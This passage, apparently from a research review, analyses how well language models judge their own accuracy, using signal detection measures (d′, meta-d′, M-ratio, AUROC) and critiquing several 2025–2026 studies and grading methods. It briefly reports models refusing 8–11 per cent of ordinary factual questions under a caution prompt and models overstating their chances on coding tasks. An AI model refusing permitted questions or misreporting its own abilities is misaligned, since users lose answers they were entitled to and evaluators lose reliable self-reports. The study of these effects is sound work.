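| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

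All nine M-ratios are below 1 but not close to zero, so the models used some but not all of their evidence when rating their confidence. With this many trials, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so Servajean and Servajean also required a difference to exceed a minimum size. By that standard, GPT-5 and Mistral were more efficient than DeepSeek on the sentiment task, and GPT-5 was more efficient than DeepSeek on the speech task. The differences on the missing-word task were too uncertain to count.

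The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly from task to task, although their d′ did. Mistral's M-ratio was 0.90 on sentiment but 0.77 and 0.69 on the other two tasks. A tester who had measured Mistral on sentiment alone would have expected too high an M-ratio on the others, even though all three tasks involve short pieces of English text.

The table compares settings as well as models, because GPT-5 reasoned before it replied while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off. Reasoning may partly explain why GPT-5's d′ on the missing-word task was more than twice that of the others, since checking a sentence word by word is a good way to spot a gap.

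### Why AUROC and M-ratio can rank models oppositely

AUROC followed d′ closely across the nine rows, with a rank correlation of 0.9. When the models did the same task, their d′ values were mostly similar, so AUROC and M-ratio led to much the same conclusions. The conclusions differed when both the model and the task changed. DeepSeek on sentiment appears to judge its own answers better than Mistral on the speech task when measured by AUROC (0.80 against 0.67), but worse when measured by M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Both differences are statistically significant.

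The meta-d′ column explains the reversal. DeepSeek's ratings carried more information than Mistral's, with a meta-d′ of 2.25 against 1.77, which raised its AUROC. However, DeepSeek also had more evidence to draw on, because its d′ was 3.24 on sentiment and Mistral's was 2.30 on the speech task, so DeepSeek's ratings reflected a smaller share of that evidence. The amount of information matters more for deciding which answers to double-check, while the share is the better guide to which model is better at judging itself.

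Servajean and Servajean attribute the reversal to d′, but d′ probably doesn't fully explain it. With a finely graded scale and a central criterion, meta-d′ values of 2.25 and 1.77 would produce AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.77. The measured AUROCs differed by more than twice as much, mainly because Mistral's was so low. The likely cause is how the models used the rating scale. They used all five ratings only on the sentiment task, and on the other tasks Mistral used two of the ratings almost exclusively.

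Mistral's missing-word result shows how much this can matter. Its M-ratio was a respectable 0.69, but its AUROC was only 0.55. On a scale with two ratings, that AUROC would mean that the higher rating was just 9 percentage points more common on correct answers than on errors, which is little help in deciding which answers to check. This can happen when a model has decent evidence but gives nearly every answer the same rating.

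### Moving the criterion by instruction

In their second experiment, Servajean and Servajean dropped the confidence ratings and warned the model in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A model that responds to the warning should require stronger evidence before giving the risky answer. The table shows the type 1 criterion, c. The lower c is, the more evidence the model needs to give the first answer and the less it needs to give the second.

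| Task | Model | First answer risky | No warning | Second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Speech | GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Speech | DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Speech | Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
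| Missing word | DeepSeek | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 moved its criterion in the right direction every time, and by a large amount. If d′ stayed at 2.3 in the speech task, GPT-5 without a warning would wrongly give the first answer to about 10 per cent of the sentences that called for the second, and the second answer to 15 per cent of those that called for the first. A warning about the first answer would lower the first error rate to about 1 per cent but raise the second to 52 per cent.

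A model could also produce fewer risky answers by switching some of them at random, but this would lower d′. In the speech example, enough random switching to reach the same 52 per cent would have cut d′ from 2.3 to about 1.5. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′ between those two conditions, so GPT-5 must mostly have switched the answers for which its evidence was weakest. This is behavioural evidence of a usable uncertainty signal, obtained without asking for a confidence rating.

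The other two models responded less to the warnings. In two of the 18 comparisons with the no-warning condition, the criterion did not shift significantly, and in three more the shift was too small to be sure it mattered. The warnings also did not always leave sensitivity unchanged. GPT-5's d′ on the missing-word task differed by 41 per cent between the no-warning condition and one of the warning conditions.

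The experiment shows that a sentence in the prompt can change a model's bias, so a bias measured under one prompt is not a fixed property of the model. The models gave no confidence ratings, so the experiment does not show whether those would change in the same way. Still, when a model is asked whether it can do a task, its answer is likely to depend partly on what the prompt implies about the consequences of overstating or understating its ability.

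Rewording a question without changing the stakes seems to have less effect. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule determined how much the tool would help. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine with reasoning off, 18 said "yes" less often than the rule warranted, and nearly all the models they retested stayed on the cautious side under five rewordings. The criterion had little to do with model size. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of the neutral point.

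Part of this caution was a bias toward the word "no". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "no" meant using the tool, four of 16 models showed little caution about tools but strongly favored answering "no". Yes-or-no self-reports of capability need the same check, by asking the model both whether it would succeed and whether it would fail.

Developers can also change the criterion by altering a model's internal activity. Dong and colleagues shifted it by adding a fixed pattern to that activity, then trained models to imitate their own altered copies. The shift persisted after training without a significant change in sensitivity. A new version of a model may therefore output "I can do that" more or less often than the old one without being any better or worse at distinguishing tasks it can do from tasks it can't.

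Ordinary training for use as an assistant has a related effect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open models, before and after this training, on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. When the prompt gave the share of AI texts, the versions without this training adjusted their answers less than that information justified, while most of the trained versions adjusted them more than it justified.

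A pilot test in the same paper shows how an extreme criterion can hide sensitivity. Four commercial models judged short chat messages, and none of them labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI-written messages as AI. Judged by these answers alone, they could hardly recognise AI text. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. For the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 20 to 34 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Changing the criterion would not correct this, because it would leave the ranking the same.

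### How the rating scale changes the ratings

Mistral's reliance on two of the five ratings is typical. In *Beyond 0–100* (first titled *Rescaling Confidence*), Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92 per cent of its ratings. Cacioli cites this finding as evidence that stated numbers are crude. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68 per cent of its answers at 100, but about 79 per cent of those answers were correct.

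Dai and Wang then varied the confidence scale. Across seven models, the average M-ratio was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.77 from 0 to 10, 0.82 from 0 to 20, 0.77 from 0 to 50 and 0.76 from 0 to 100. Every model had its highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale, although the strongest, GPT-5.2, improved only slightly over the 0–100 scale (0.95 against 0.92). The gain over the 0–100 scale was just as large when they made the model's output more random or reworded the prompt.

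Raising the bottom of the scale made the ratings worse. When 60 meant no confidence at all, the models still gave ratings near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. The models also still favoured round numbers when the range was unusual. On a scale from 3 to 38, more than half of the ratings were multiples of five, and as many as 21 per cent of one model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

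The counts of round numbers are reliable, but the M-ratios are not. Meta-d′ requires a choice between two kinds of stimulus, and none of the three type 1 tasks has one. MMLU questions have four options, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with free numerical answers, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is used in its multiple-choice form. Dai and Wang instead calculate d′ from how often correct and incorrect answers receive high confidence, which is a type 2 quantity and not a measure of skill at the task. Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio no longer measures efficiency.

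The published figures support this. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives the d′ used to calculate that ratio. It is between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models, even though their accuracy ranges from 68 to 81 per cent. A real measure of task skill would have differed more between the models. The M-ratios are therefore roughly half the meta-d′ values and don't correct for skill.

Another weakness of the comparison between scales is that the formula Dai and Wang give for meta-d′ is the one for type 2 d′. Barrett and colleagues showed that type 2 d′ depends on where the threshold for high confidence lies. Dai and Wang set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the scale, such as 90 per cent of the way up. A rating of 95 is above that point on a scale from 0 to 100 but below it on a scale from 60 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 counts as high. Some of the apparent gain or loss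 in self-knowledge could therefore come from ratings crossing the threshold when the scale changes. AUROC would be safer for this comparison because it needs no threshold.

Calibration error was also lowest on the 0–20 scale, which gives some support for using it, but the evidence more strongly supports counting how often each rating occurs before calculating anything else. Servajean and Servajean accept that a scale with a different number of steps could have changed their own results.

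### An earlier attempt to remove task skill

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, met the two-choice requirement by pairing the correct option of each multiple-choice question with each wrong option and showing every pair in both orders. A question with four options thus becomes six questions with two. They did this for eight data sets, from mathematics to medicine and business ethics, and tested LLaMA2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which are long outdated.

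The method then closely resembles the fitting procedure for meta-d′, and the result is essentially an M-ratio. One difference is that the fit to the confidence ratings keeps the criterion's absolute position fixed, whereas the usual procedure fixes its position relative to d′. This matters only for a model that favours one answer. Wang and colleagues also require accuracy to rise with every step of confidence, but two equal bell curves already guarantee this once the thresholds are in the right order.

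The average ratios depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the confidence:

| Model | Stated confidence | Stated confidence with candidate answers | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in every column, but GPT-3.5 with repeated answers did much better than GPT-4 with a plain stated number. The ratio of 0.36 therefore describes GPT-4 when questioned in one particular way. For the last column, the researchers inferred confidence from how consistently the model answered instead of asking the model to report it.

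Wang and colleagues show that the ratio hardly changes between data sets, and they offer this as evidence that the method separates metacognition from task skill. For GPT-3.5 with plain stated confidence, all eight values lie between 0.319 and 0.328. AUROC and calibration error vary far more.

This stability is a reason for doubt, because a formula that always returned 0.32, whatever the data, would be just as stable. The spread is also smaller than sampling error should produce. Servajean and Servajean had at least 10,000 trials per estimate, and their sampling error was still 2 per cent or more of each M-ratio. Wang and colleagues report variation below 1 per cent, across subjects as different as date puzzles and medicine. It is hard to see how real data could produce such even results, and Mistral's drop from 0.90 to 0.69 between tasks suggests that efficiency is not that constant. A better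 test would corrupt the confidence ratings on purpose and check that the ratio falls, as Rahnev did with human data.

### Too few errors

An experiment cannot measure metacognitive sensitivity if the model makes hardly any errors. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 fictional patient descriptions and asked models to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, got 93.5 per cent of 108 scored trials right. Its AUROC was 0.876, its d′ was 3.46 and its meta-d′ was only 1.07, giving an M-ratio of 0.31.

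That M-ratio depends on seven errors. They all came from two of the twelve kinds of case, and since each description appeared under three prompts, they involve at most six descriptions. An ideal observer with a central criterion and an AUROC of 0.876 would have a meta-d′ of about 2.7, far above 1.07, so the two measures are incompatible. Nazzal rightly treats the M-ratio as exploratory.

The averages also do not show the most useful result, which is that missing information lowered the model's confidence but conflicting information did not. When a moderately clear Alzheimer-type case included some conflicting signs of depression, accuracy was 44 per cent and average confidence was 73 per cent.

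GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, so its AUROC, which compares confidence on correct and incorrect answers, was undefined. Its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence.

This problem grows as models improve, and no meta-d′ results appear to have been published for models released in the second half of 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. In its sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised every fully human text as human and 96.5 per cent of the fully AI-written texts as AI. With no false alarms, d′ is infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding a fraction of a trial to each count, but then the estimate depends on how many texts they used.

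The latest models still make errors on harder questions. When asked who wrote an anonymous text, Fable 5.2 was right 87 per cent of the time if it gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more. It also identified the writers of 55 per cent of a set of 15,000 unpublished peer reviews. So the latest models' confidence can be informative on difficult tasks. However, meta-d′ does not apply to this kind of question, because the possible answers include anyone who has ever published.

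### From simple judgements to real abilities

Two-choice experiments separate sensitivity from bias cleanly because each item has a known answer, there are only two possible responses, and the researcher can collect thousands of comparable trials. The tasks that matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation have none of these features. Breaking into a computer network takes many dependent steps and can succeed in different ways, and there is no second category of stimulus to distinguish it from. A capability self-report also concerns work the model has not yet done.

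Some parts of a dangerous task fit the format. A tester could show a model pairs of programs, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and ask which program in each pair has the flaw and how sure the model is. This material is much closer to the real concern than film-review sentiment or missing articles. The test would measure how well the model knows when it has recognised a flaw, but not whether it knows that it could exploit one.

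Realistic work also takes place in long exchanges, where a model receives the results of its earlier attempts. Servajean and Servajean excluded this by starting a new conversation for every sentence. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged the source of items and rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and feedback reversed the link between confidence and accuracy. If that result holds more widely, an M-ratio from isolated questions may be a poor guide to a model's confidence halfway through a long task.

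## Reanalyses of open-ended answers

Most of what people ask a language model has no fixed pair of possible answers. A model asked for the capital of Australia could name any city or write a paragraph. Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, the source of the opening example about Models A and B, applies signal detection theory to open-ended factual questions. Cacioli published it in March 2026 and revised it twice by July. Each revision overturned a main result.

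The study covers four small, older open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B before and after its training as an assistant, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2. They produced 224,000 answers to questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Cacioli used the average log probability of the tokens in each answer as the measure of confidence, rather than asking the models for ratings.

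### One study, three sets of results

The March version ranked the models by M-ratio. In the second version, Cacioli dropped M-ratio as unsuitable for open-ended questions and instead measured how much information the token probabilities carry about correctness. The new measure reversed the ranking of the same four models.

The July version kept the new measure but regraded the answers. The original grading program was biased against long answers, and a check against 1,830 human judgements showed that it had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's. Cacioli had earlier reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, but this pattern did not hold after the regrading. The rank correlation is zero on Natural Questions. It is still −0.80 on TriviaQA, but four unrelated pairs of numbers would give −0.80 or lower one time in six.

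The results by subject also changed. With M-ratio, the weakest subject varied by model. With the new measure and the old grades, it was science and technology for three models and geography for Gemma-2. With the new measure and the corrected grades, it was science and technology for all four.

### Why M-ratio stays near 1

Computing d′ requires two kinds of stimulus and two possible responses, and a trivia question has neither. Researchers usually get around this by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) sorts the answers by token probability into eight groups of equal size.

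1. Treat the four upper groups as if the model had responded "this is correct", and the four lower groups as if it had responded "this is wrong".
2. Take the share of right answers in the upper half as the hit rate and the share of wrong answers there as the false-alarm rate, and calculate d′ from them.
3. Treat the four groups within each half as four levels of confidence in that response.
4. Fit meta-d′ to those levels and divide it by d′.

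Suppose the confidence signal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and another for wrong ones, and the means are a distance s apart. With the cut halfway between them, the hit rate is Φ(s/2) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−s/2), so d′ equals s. Among the answers above the cut, the shares that lie more than t beyond it are

right answers: Φ(s/2 − t) / Φ(s/2)

wrong answers: Φ(−s/2 − t) / Φ(−s/2)

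These are the equations used earlier to fit meta-d′, with s in place of m. The fit therefore returns s wherever the cut is placed, and the M-ratio is s divided by s, which is 1.

| Distance between right and wrong answers (s) | AUROC | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

As in Dai and Wang's study, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the confidence signal, so there is no separate decision to compare the confidence with. A nearly worthless signal therefore gets the same score as a nearly perfect one.

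Published M-ratios for open-ended questions differ from 1 for other reasons. The two distributions may have different spreads or may not be bell curves, and small samples add noise.

### A failed attempt to use the scores

In the March results, the assistant version of Llama-3-8B had an M-ratio of 0.788 on science and technology and between 0.962 and 1.198 on the other subjects. Cacioli treated the low science score as a diagnosis and trained the model on 651 science examples meant to raise its confidence when it was right. The training doubled the average gap in token probability between right and wrong science answers but did not raise meta-d′, which was 0.66 before training and 0.54 after.

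Cacioli blames quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. The diagnosis used a version with roughly 5 bits per parameter, and the test after training used 16 bits. When the untrained model answered the same 3,000 questions in both formats, the ranking of subjects by M-ratio in one format did not correlate with the ranking in the other, but the ranking by AUROC was identical in both.

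The table gives those results and adds one column. The new column shows how far apart average confidence in right and wrong answers would have to be to produce the measured AUROC, if confidence followed a normal distribution with the same spread for both.

| Subject and format | d′ | Distance implied by AUROC | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 5-bit | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 1.35 |
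| Geography, 5-bit | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| History, 5-bit | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Arts, 5-bit | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Science, 16-bit | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.44 |
| Geography, 16-bit | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| History, 16-bit | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Arts, 16-bit | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.54 |

In all eight rows, the implied distance lies between d′ and meta-d′, as would be expected if the two were rough estimates of the same quantity, one from the middle cut and the other from the finer steps on either side. In that case, the M-ratio mostly reflects which estimate happened to be higher. The "d′" does not measure skill. In the 16-bit format, the model got 69.6 per cent of the science questions right and 66.8 per cent of the history questions, yet its d′ was much lower on science.

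The number format is probably not the main cause either. Science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects in March and the highest on the new questions, and both figures come from the 5-bit format. (Elsewhere in the quantisation paper, Cacioli writes that arts was the weakest subject in both samples, which contradicts the March figures.) Chance is a more likely cause. When Cacioli compared the science training with an equal amount of training spread over all four subjects, the difference in meta-d′ on science was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.42. Meta-d′ itself is mostly around 0.5, so with that much uncertainty the order of the subjects could easily change by chance.

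Servajean and Servajean are more permissive than Cacioli. They allow researchers to relabel open-ended answers as correct or incorrect and apply the meta-d′ method, but warn that the assumptions of signal detection theory must then be at least tenable. In the derivation above, those assumptions hold perfectly and the M-ratio is still uninformative. Their position is easier to defend if the model makes a real decision between the two labels. A tester could show it a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is right, and then ask how sure it is of that verdict. This is a proper two-choice task, but its M-ratio would describe the model's insight into how well it checks answers, which may differ from its insight into how well it produces them.

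### The share of uncertainty that confidence removes

Cacioli's replacement for M-ratio is Dayan's meta-I, the number of bits of uncertainty that confidence removes, divided by the total uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The ratio is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether an answer is correct and 1 if it predicts correctness perfectly. It needs only a grade and a confidence value for each answer, whereas M-ratio requires a two-way decision.

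Gemma-2's answers to TriviaQA, sorted into quarters by token probability, are a convenient example. The accuracies appear to predate the regrading, so they are more useful for showing the arithmetic than for measuring the model's performance.

| Quarter of answers | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 31.4% | 0.898 |
| Second | 53.9% | 0.996 |
| Third | 69.0% | 0.893 |
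| Most confident | 85.9% | 0.587 |
| All answers | 60.0% | 0.971 |

The four quarters average 0.843 bits. Confidence therefore removes about 0.127 bits (0.971 − 0.843), or 13 per cent of the original uncertainty. The second quarter contributes nothing to this reduction because its accuracy is close to 50 per cent.

With the corrected grades, the four models' scores range from 0.151 to 0.300, so even the best signal leaves 70 per cent of the uncertainty in place. The best signal is about twice as informative as the worst, a difference that expected calibration error doesn't show.

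Dividing by H(correct) does not adjust for task performance on open-ended questions as M-ratio does on two-choice ones. H(correct) is 0.97 bits at 40 per cent accuracy and 0.88 at 70 per cent, so the division barely changes a comparison between models in that range. It also cannot account for the kind of errors a model makes. A weak model fails many questions that are plainly beyond it, and those failures are easy to flag. A stronger model gets most of those questions right, and its remaining errors are subtler. Cacioli accepts that a comparison of four models cannot separate this effect from a difference in self-knowledge.

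Normalised information does predict the benefit of selective answering, in which a system keeps its more confident answers and withholds the rest. Keeping only the more confident half of the Gemma-2 answers in the table raises accuracy from 60.0 to 77.4 per cent. Under the same grading, Mistral's accuracy rises from 42.7 to 70.7 per cent and that of the base version of Llama-3 from 42.8 to 68.1. Gemma-2 is still the most accurate after selection, but it gains the least. With the corrected grades, the four models rank in the same order by gain as by normalised information, which isn't surprising because both figures come from the same grades and token probabilities. The match still makes it sensible to check normalised information, as well as accuracy after selection, before building a system that defers when its confidence is low.

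### Temperature and unequal spread

In a companion study, Cacioli tested whether changing a model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens, has the same effect as changing the rewards and penalties given to a person. In experiments on people, changing these payoffs shifts the criterion but does not change sensitivity. Three of the four models (all except Gemma-2) answered factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, in 168,000 trials.

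The analogy between temperature and payoffs failed because sensitivity rose when the criterion moved. For the base version of Llama-3, AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.751 at the lowest temperature to 0.857 at the highest, while accuracy fell. Payoffs change how a person responds to a stimulus, whereas temperature changes the answer that the model is supposed to judge. A likely reason for the higher AUROC is that a high temperature produces extra mistakes made of improbable words, which are easy to spot from their token probabilities. A model can therefore appear to know itself better because it makes more mistakes that are easy to detect. In the main study, which used a narrower range of temperatures, normalised information hardly changed for three of the four models even though their accuracy fell.

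Prompts did not move the criterion cleanly either. In the assistant versions of Llama-3 and Mistral, an instruction to be cautious shifted it only slightly and lowered sensitivity. The instruction also made them refuse 10.6 and 8.0 per cent of the questions, respectively. GPT-5's criterion made large, orderly shifts on two-choice tasks, but there the model had to choose an answer, whereas the criterion here is a level of token probability that the models never had to act on.

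The companion study also tested the equal-variance assumption. A plot of z of the hit rate against z of the false-alarm rate, with one point for each confidence threshold, is a straight line with a slope of 1 if the bell curves for right and wrong answers are equally wide. A slope below 1 means that the signal varies more for right answers than for wrong ones. Cacioli found slopes of 0.52 to 0.63 for the assistant models and 0.77 to 0.87 for the base model, compared with about 0.80 in human recognition memory. One explanation is that the model has learned some right answers thoroughly and barely learned others, while wrong answers are more alike.

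The exact slopes are doubtful. On TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, the slopes for the assistant versions of Llama-3 and Mistral were 0.63 and 0.57. In the July version of the main paper, all slopes are between 0.78 and 1.18. Both papers use the same models and type of confidence signal, so differences in grading or fitting must account for the change. The assumption of equal spread looks unsafe in both papers, but researchers cannot yet treat the slope as a fixed property of a model.

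Another test in the companion study shows that much of the token-probability signal reflects fluency. Cacioli gave the models correct answers in someone else's wording, and in most conditions they assigned these lower probabilities than their own wrong answers. They assigned far lower probabilities to random wrong answers than to the correct ones, so they did have information about truth, but familiar phrasing could outweigh it. Cacioli also tried to check the results against a four-option version of the questions, but the assistant models got 97.5 per cent right, which left too few errors to analyse.

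### How grading errors imitate self-knowledge

A scorer that misses matches can bias comparisons between models if it misses more for some models than for others. When human judges examined the grades in the main study, the miss rate for one model was twice that for another. In the companion study, where the scorer missed 30.1 per cent of matches, Cacioli argued that the misses lowered sensitivity by a similar amount everywhere and so left comparisons intact. Changing the threshold for accepting a match from 0.80 to 0.90 moved AUROC by no more than 0.007, but this test could not detect a fault that all the thresholds share, such as a bias against long answers.

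Marking right answers as wrong can also raise a model's apparent self-knowledge. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and has high confidence in three-quarters of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones. The scorer marks 200 of the right answers as wrong.

| Grading | High confidence: marked right / wrong | Low confidence: marked right / wrong | Normalised information | AUROC |
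|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 600 / 50 | 200 / 150 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 200 misses at random | 450 / 200 | 150 / 200 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 200 misses, 150 of them at low confidence | 550 / 100 | 50 / 300 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

The answers and the confidence are identical in every row. Measured accuracy is 60 per cent in both rows with misses, so a tester could not tell from accuracy alone that one set of grades had cut the measure by more than two-thirds and the other had doubled it. The gap between 0.05 and 0.37 is wider than the range Cacioli reports across four models.

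Uneven misses are quite likely in practice, because answer length affects both the grade and the confidence. A scorer that compares a long answer with a two-word key may grade it wrongly. Long answers also contain many connecting words, which are easy to predict and change the average token probability. A model that tends to explain its answers can therefore get a different self-knowledge score from one that answers in a word or two, even if their actual self-knowledge is the same.

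Replacing the scorer introduces other errors. Counting an answer as correct if it contains the right name anywhere solves the problem of length, but *Not One Belief* (2026) shows that this method also accepts answers that reject the right name. For example, a reply that the painter was Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper, gets full credit when the right answer is Hopper. The researchers also tried a language model as the judge, but it fell short of the accuracy standard they had set in advance, so they kept name matching as their main method.

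Judges of this kind can be very accurate on clear cases. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), seven language models graded 330 constructed answers whose correct grades were known. Each model got at least 96.7 per cent right, compared with 63.3 per cent for a rule-based program. An audit in the same project found that some answers were graded on only their first 2,000 characters, another error that depends on length. Judges may also give longer answers higher grades regardless of quality. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes a simulated example in which a new feature improves answers by 1.5 points but also shortens them. The judge's bias toward longer text cancels almost the entire gain, so the feature appears useless until a random sample of human grades is used to correct the result.

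Capability testing depends heavily on grading of this sort, since most of the tasks are open-ended. A computer can check some of them, for example by running an attack program against a test machine, but a written plan for a laboratory procedure needs a reader who can tell whether it would work. RAND, an American research organisation, tested automatic graders on open-ended evaluations and found average errors between 9 and 25 percentage points. The best graders matched or beat a small group of human non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. Still, errors of that size could easily obscure the differences between models in Cacioli's study. The weak results on science and technology are another reason for caution, although trivia questions about science are very different from laboratory work.

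A tester who wants to compare models' self-knowledge should therefore have people grade a random sample of answers from every model, and should compare the scorer's mistakes at high and low confidence. A single overall error rate would hide the difference between the last two rows of the table above. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of self-knowledge in language models, one of the researchers audited 420 items and disagreed with the automatic label on 42. In the one experiment checked in full, all 35 disagreements arose because software had misread the model's reply. Human grades also need checking. When five people graded another 600 items, they all agreed on only 85.5 per cent of them.

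## Experiments in which models predict success before trying

The confidence signals in the last two sections came with an answer or after it. Confidence given before an attempt is much closer to a model's report of its own capability. Researchers have collected it mostly on programming tasks, where automatic tests check whether the code works, which largely avoids the grading errors that distorted the trivia results.

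### One-step coding tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, each of which requires writing a single Python function. They asked each model to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of solving the task in one attempt, without solving it yet, and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". Each model then attempted every task separately. They tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025.

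Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, despite the warning. Most models still had an AUROC above 0.5, so they tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. In signal detection terms, the overconfidence is bias and the AUROC measures sensitivity. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was very overconfident but still had some sensitivity. In their earlier essay, Barkan and colleagues calculated that if it attempted every task that it gave better than even odds, it would attempt all of them, including the many it could not do. With a stricter cut-off, the same estimates separated its successes from its failures better than chance.

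Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by capability, measured as their average score on four benchmarks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The GPT and Llama families showed neither trend.

The fall in overconfidence is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because overconfidence here is the average estimate minus the success rate. It falls when a model gets better at coding, even if its estimates never change. The rise in AUROC is a better sign that newer Claude models had learned something about which tasks they would fail, but it comes from a handful of models from one company.

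### Why hidden reasoning spoils the estimate

With hidden reasoning switched on, a model could draft a short Python function before giving its estimate, even though the prompt told it not to. The estimate would then be a type 2 judgement about finished work. It would not necessarily be better, since Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

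Setting the reasoning allowance to zero solves this problem, but the results then describe recent models in a weakened state. A model's estimates might be better or worse if it had time to think about the task without solving it. Researchers can avoid this limitation by using longer tasks, such as repairing a program, which a model cannot do through private reasoning before it has opened the program.

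### What AUROC measures when there is no d′

Researchers cannot convert these AUROCs into M-ratios, because writing a function, like answering a trivia question, is not a two-choice task. The model also gives its estimate before making any decision that the estimate could refer to. The AUROCs are therefore not corrected for the tasks in the test, and they depend heavily on how much those tasks differ in difficulty.

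A model's AUROC depends on the mix of tasks in the test as well as on how well the model knows its chances. For example, a model might correctly report a 40 per cent chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 60 per cent chance on each of another 50. It can expect 50 successes, 30 of them from the second group, and 50 failures, 20 of them from the second group. These results give an AUROC of 0.60, and no forecaster with the same information could expect to do better on this test. If the test also includes 50 tasks that the model always solves and 50 that it never solves, and its estimates for these are also exact, the AUROC rises to 0.90.

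*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports results for untrained Qwen2.5 agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Early in a run, the agents' confidence had an AUROC of about 0.83 for comparisons between different tasks. For comparisons between successful and failed runs of the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 in one set of results and 0.46 in the other. The agents' confidence distinguished easy chores from hard ones but was a poor predictor of which runs of the same chore would fail.

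Repeated attempts at one task look identical in advance, so the sensitivity of an estimate made before any attempt has to come entirely from differences between tasks. In their essay, Barkan and colleagues raise the related worry that BigCodeBench might be a "low contrast" test, whose easy and hard tasks are difficult to tell apart. They argue that trends within a model family would be meaningful anyway. This holds only if the spread of difficulty stays about the same from one model to the next. It may not, because tasks that were uncertain for an older model can become routine for a newer one.

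### Estimates during long tasks

To test models that could reason freely, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after each call and gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. The researchers told the model in the prompt that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the task.

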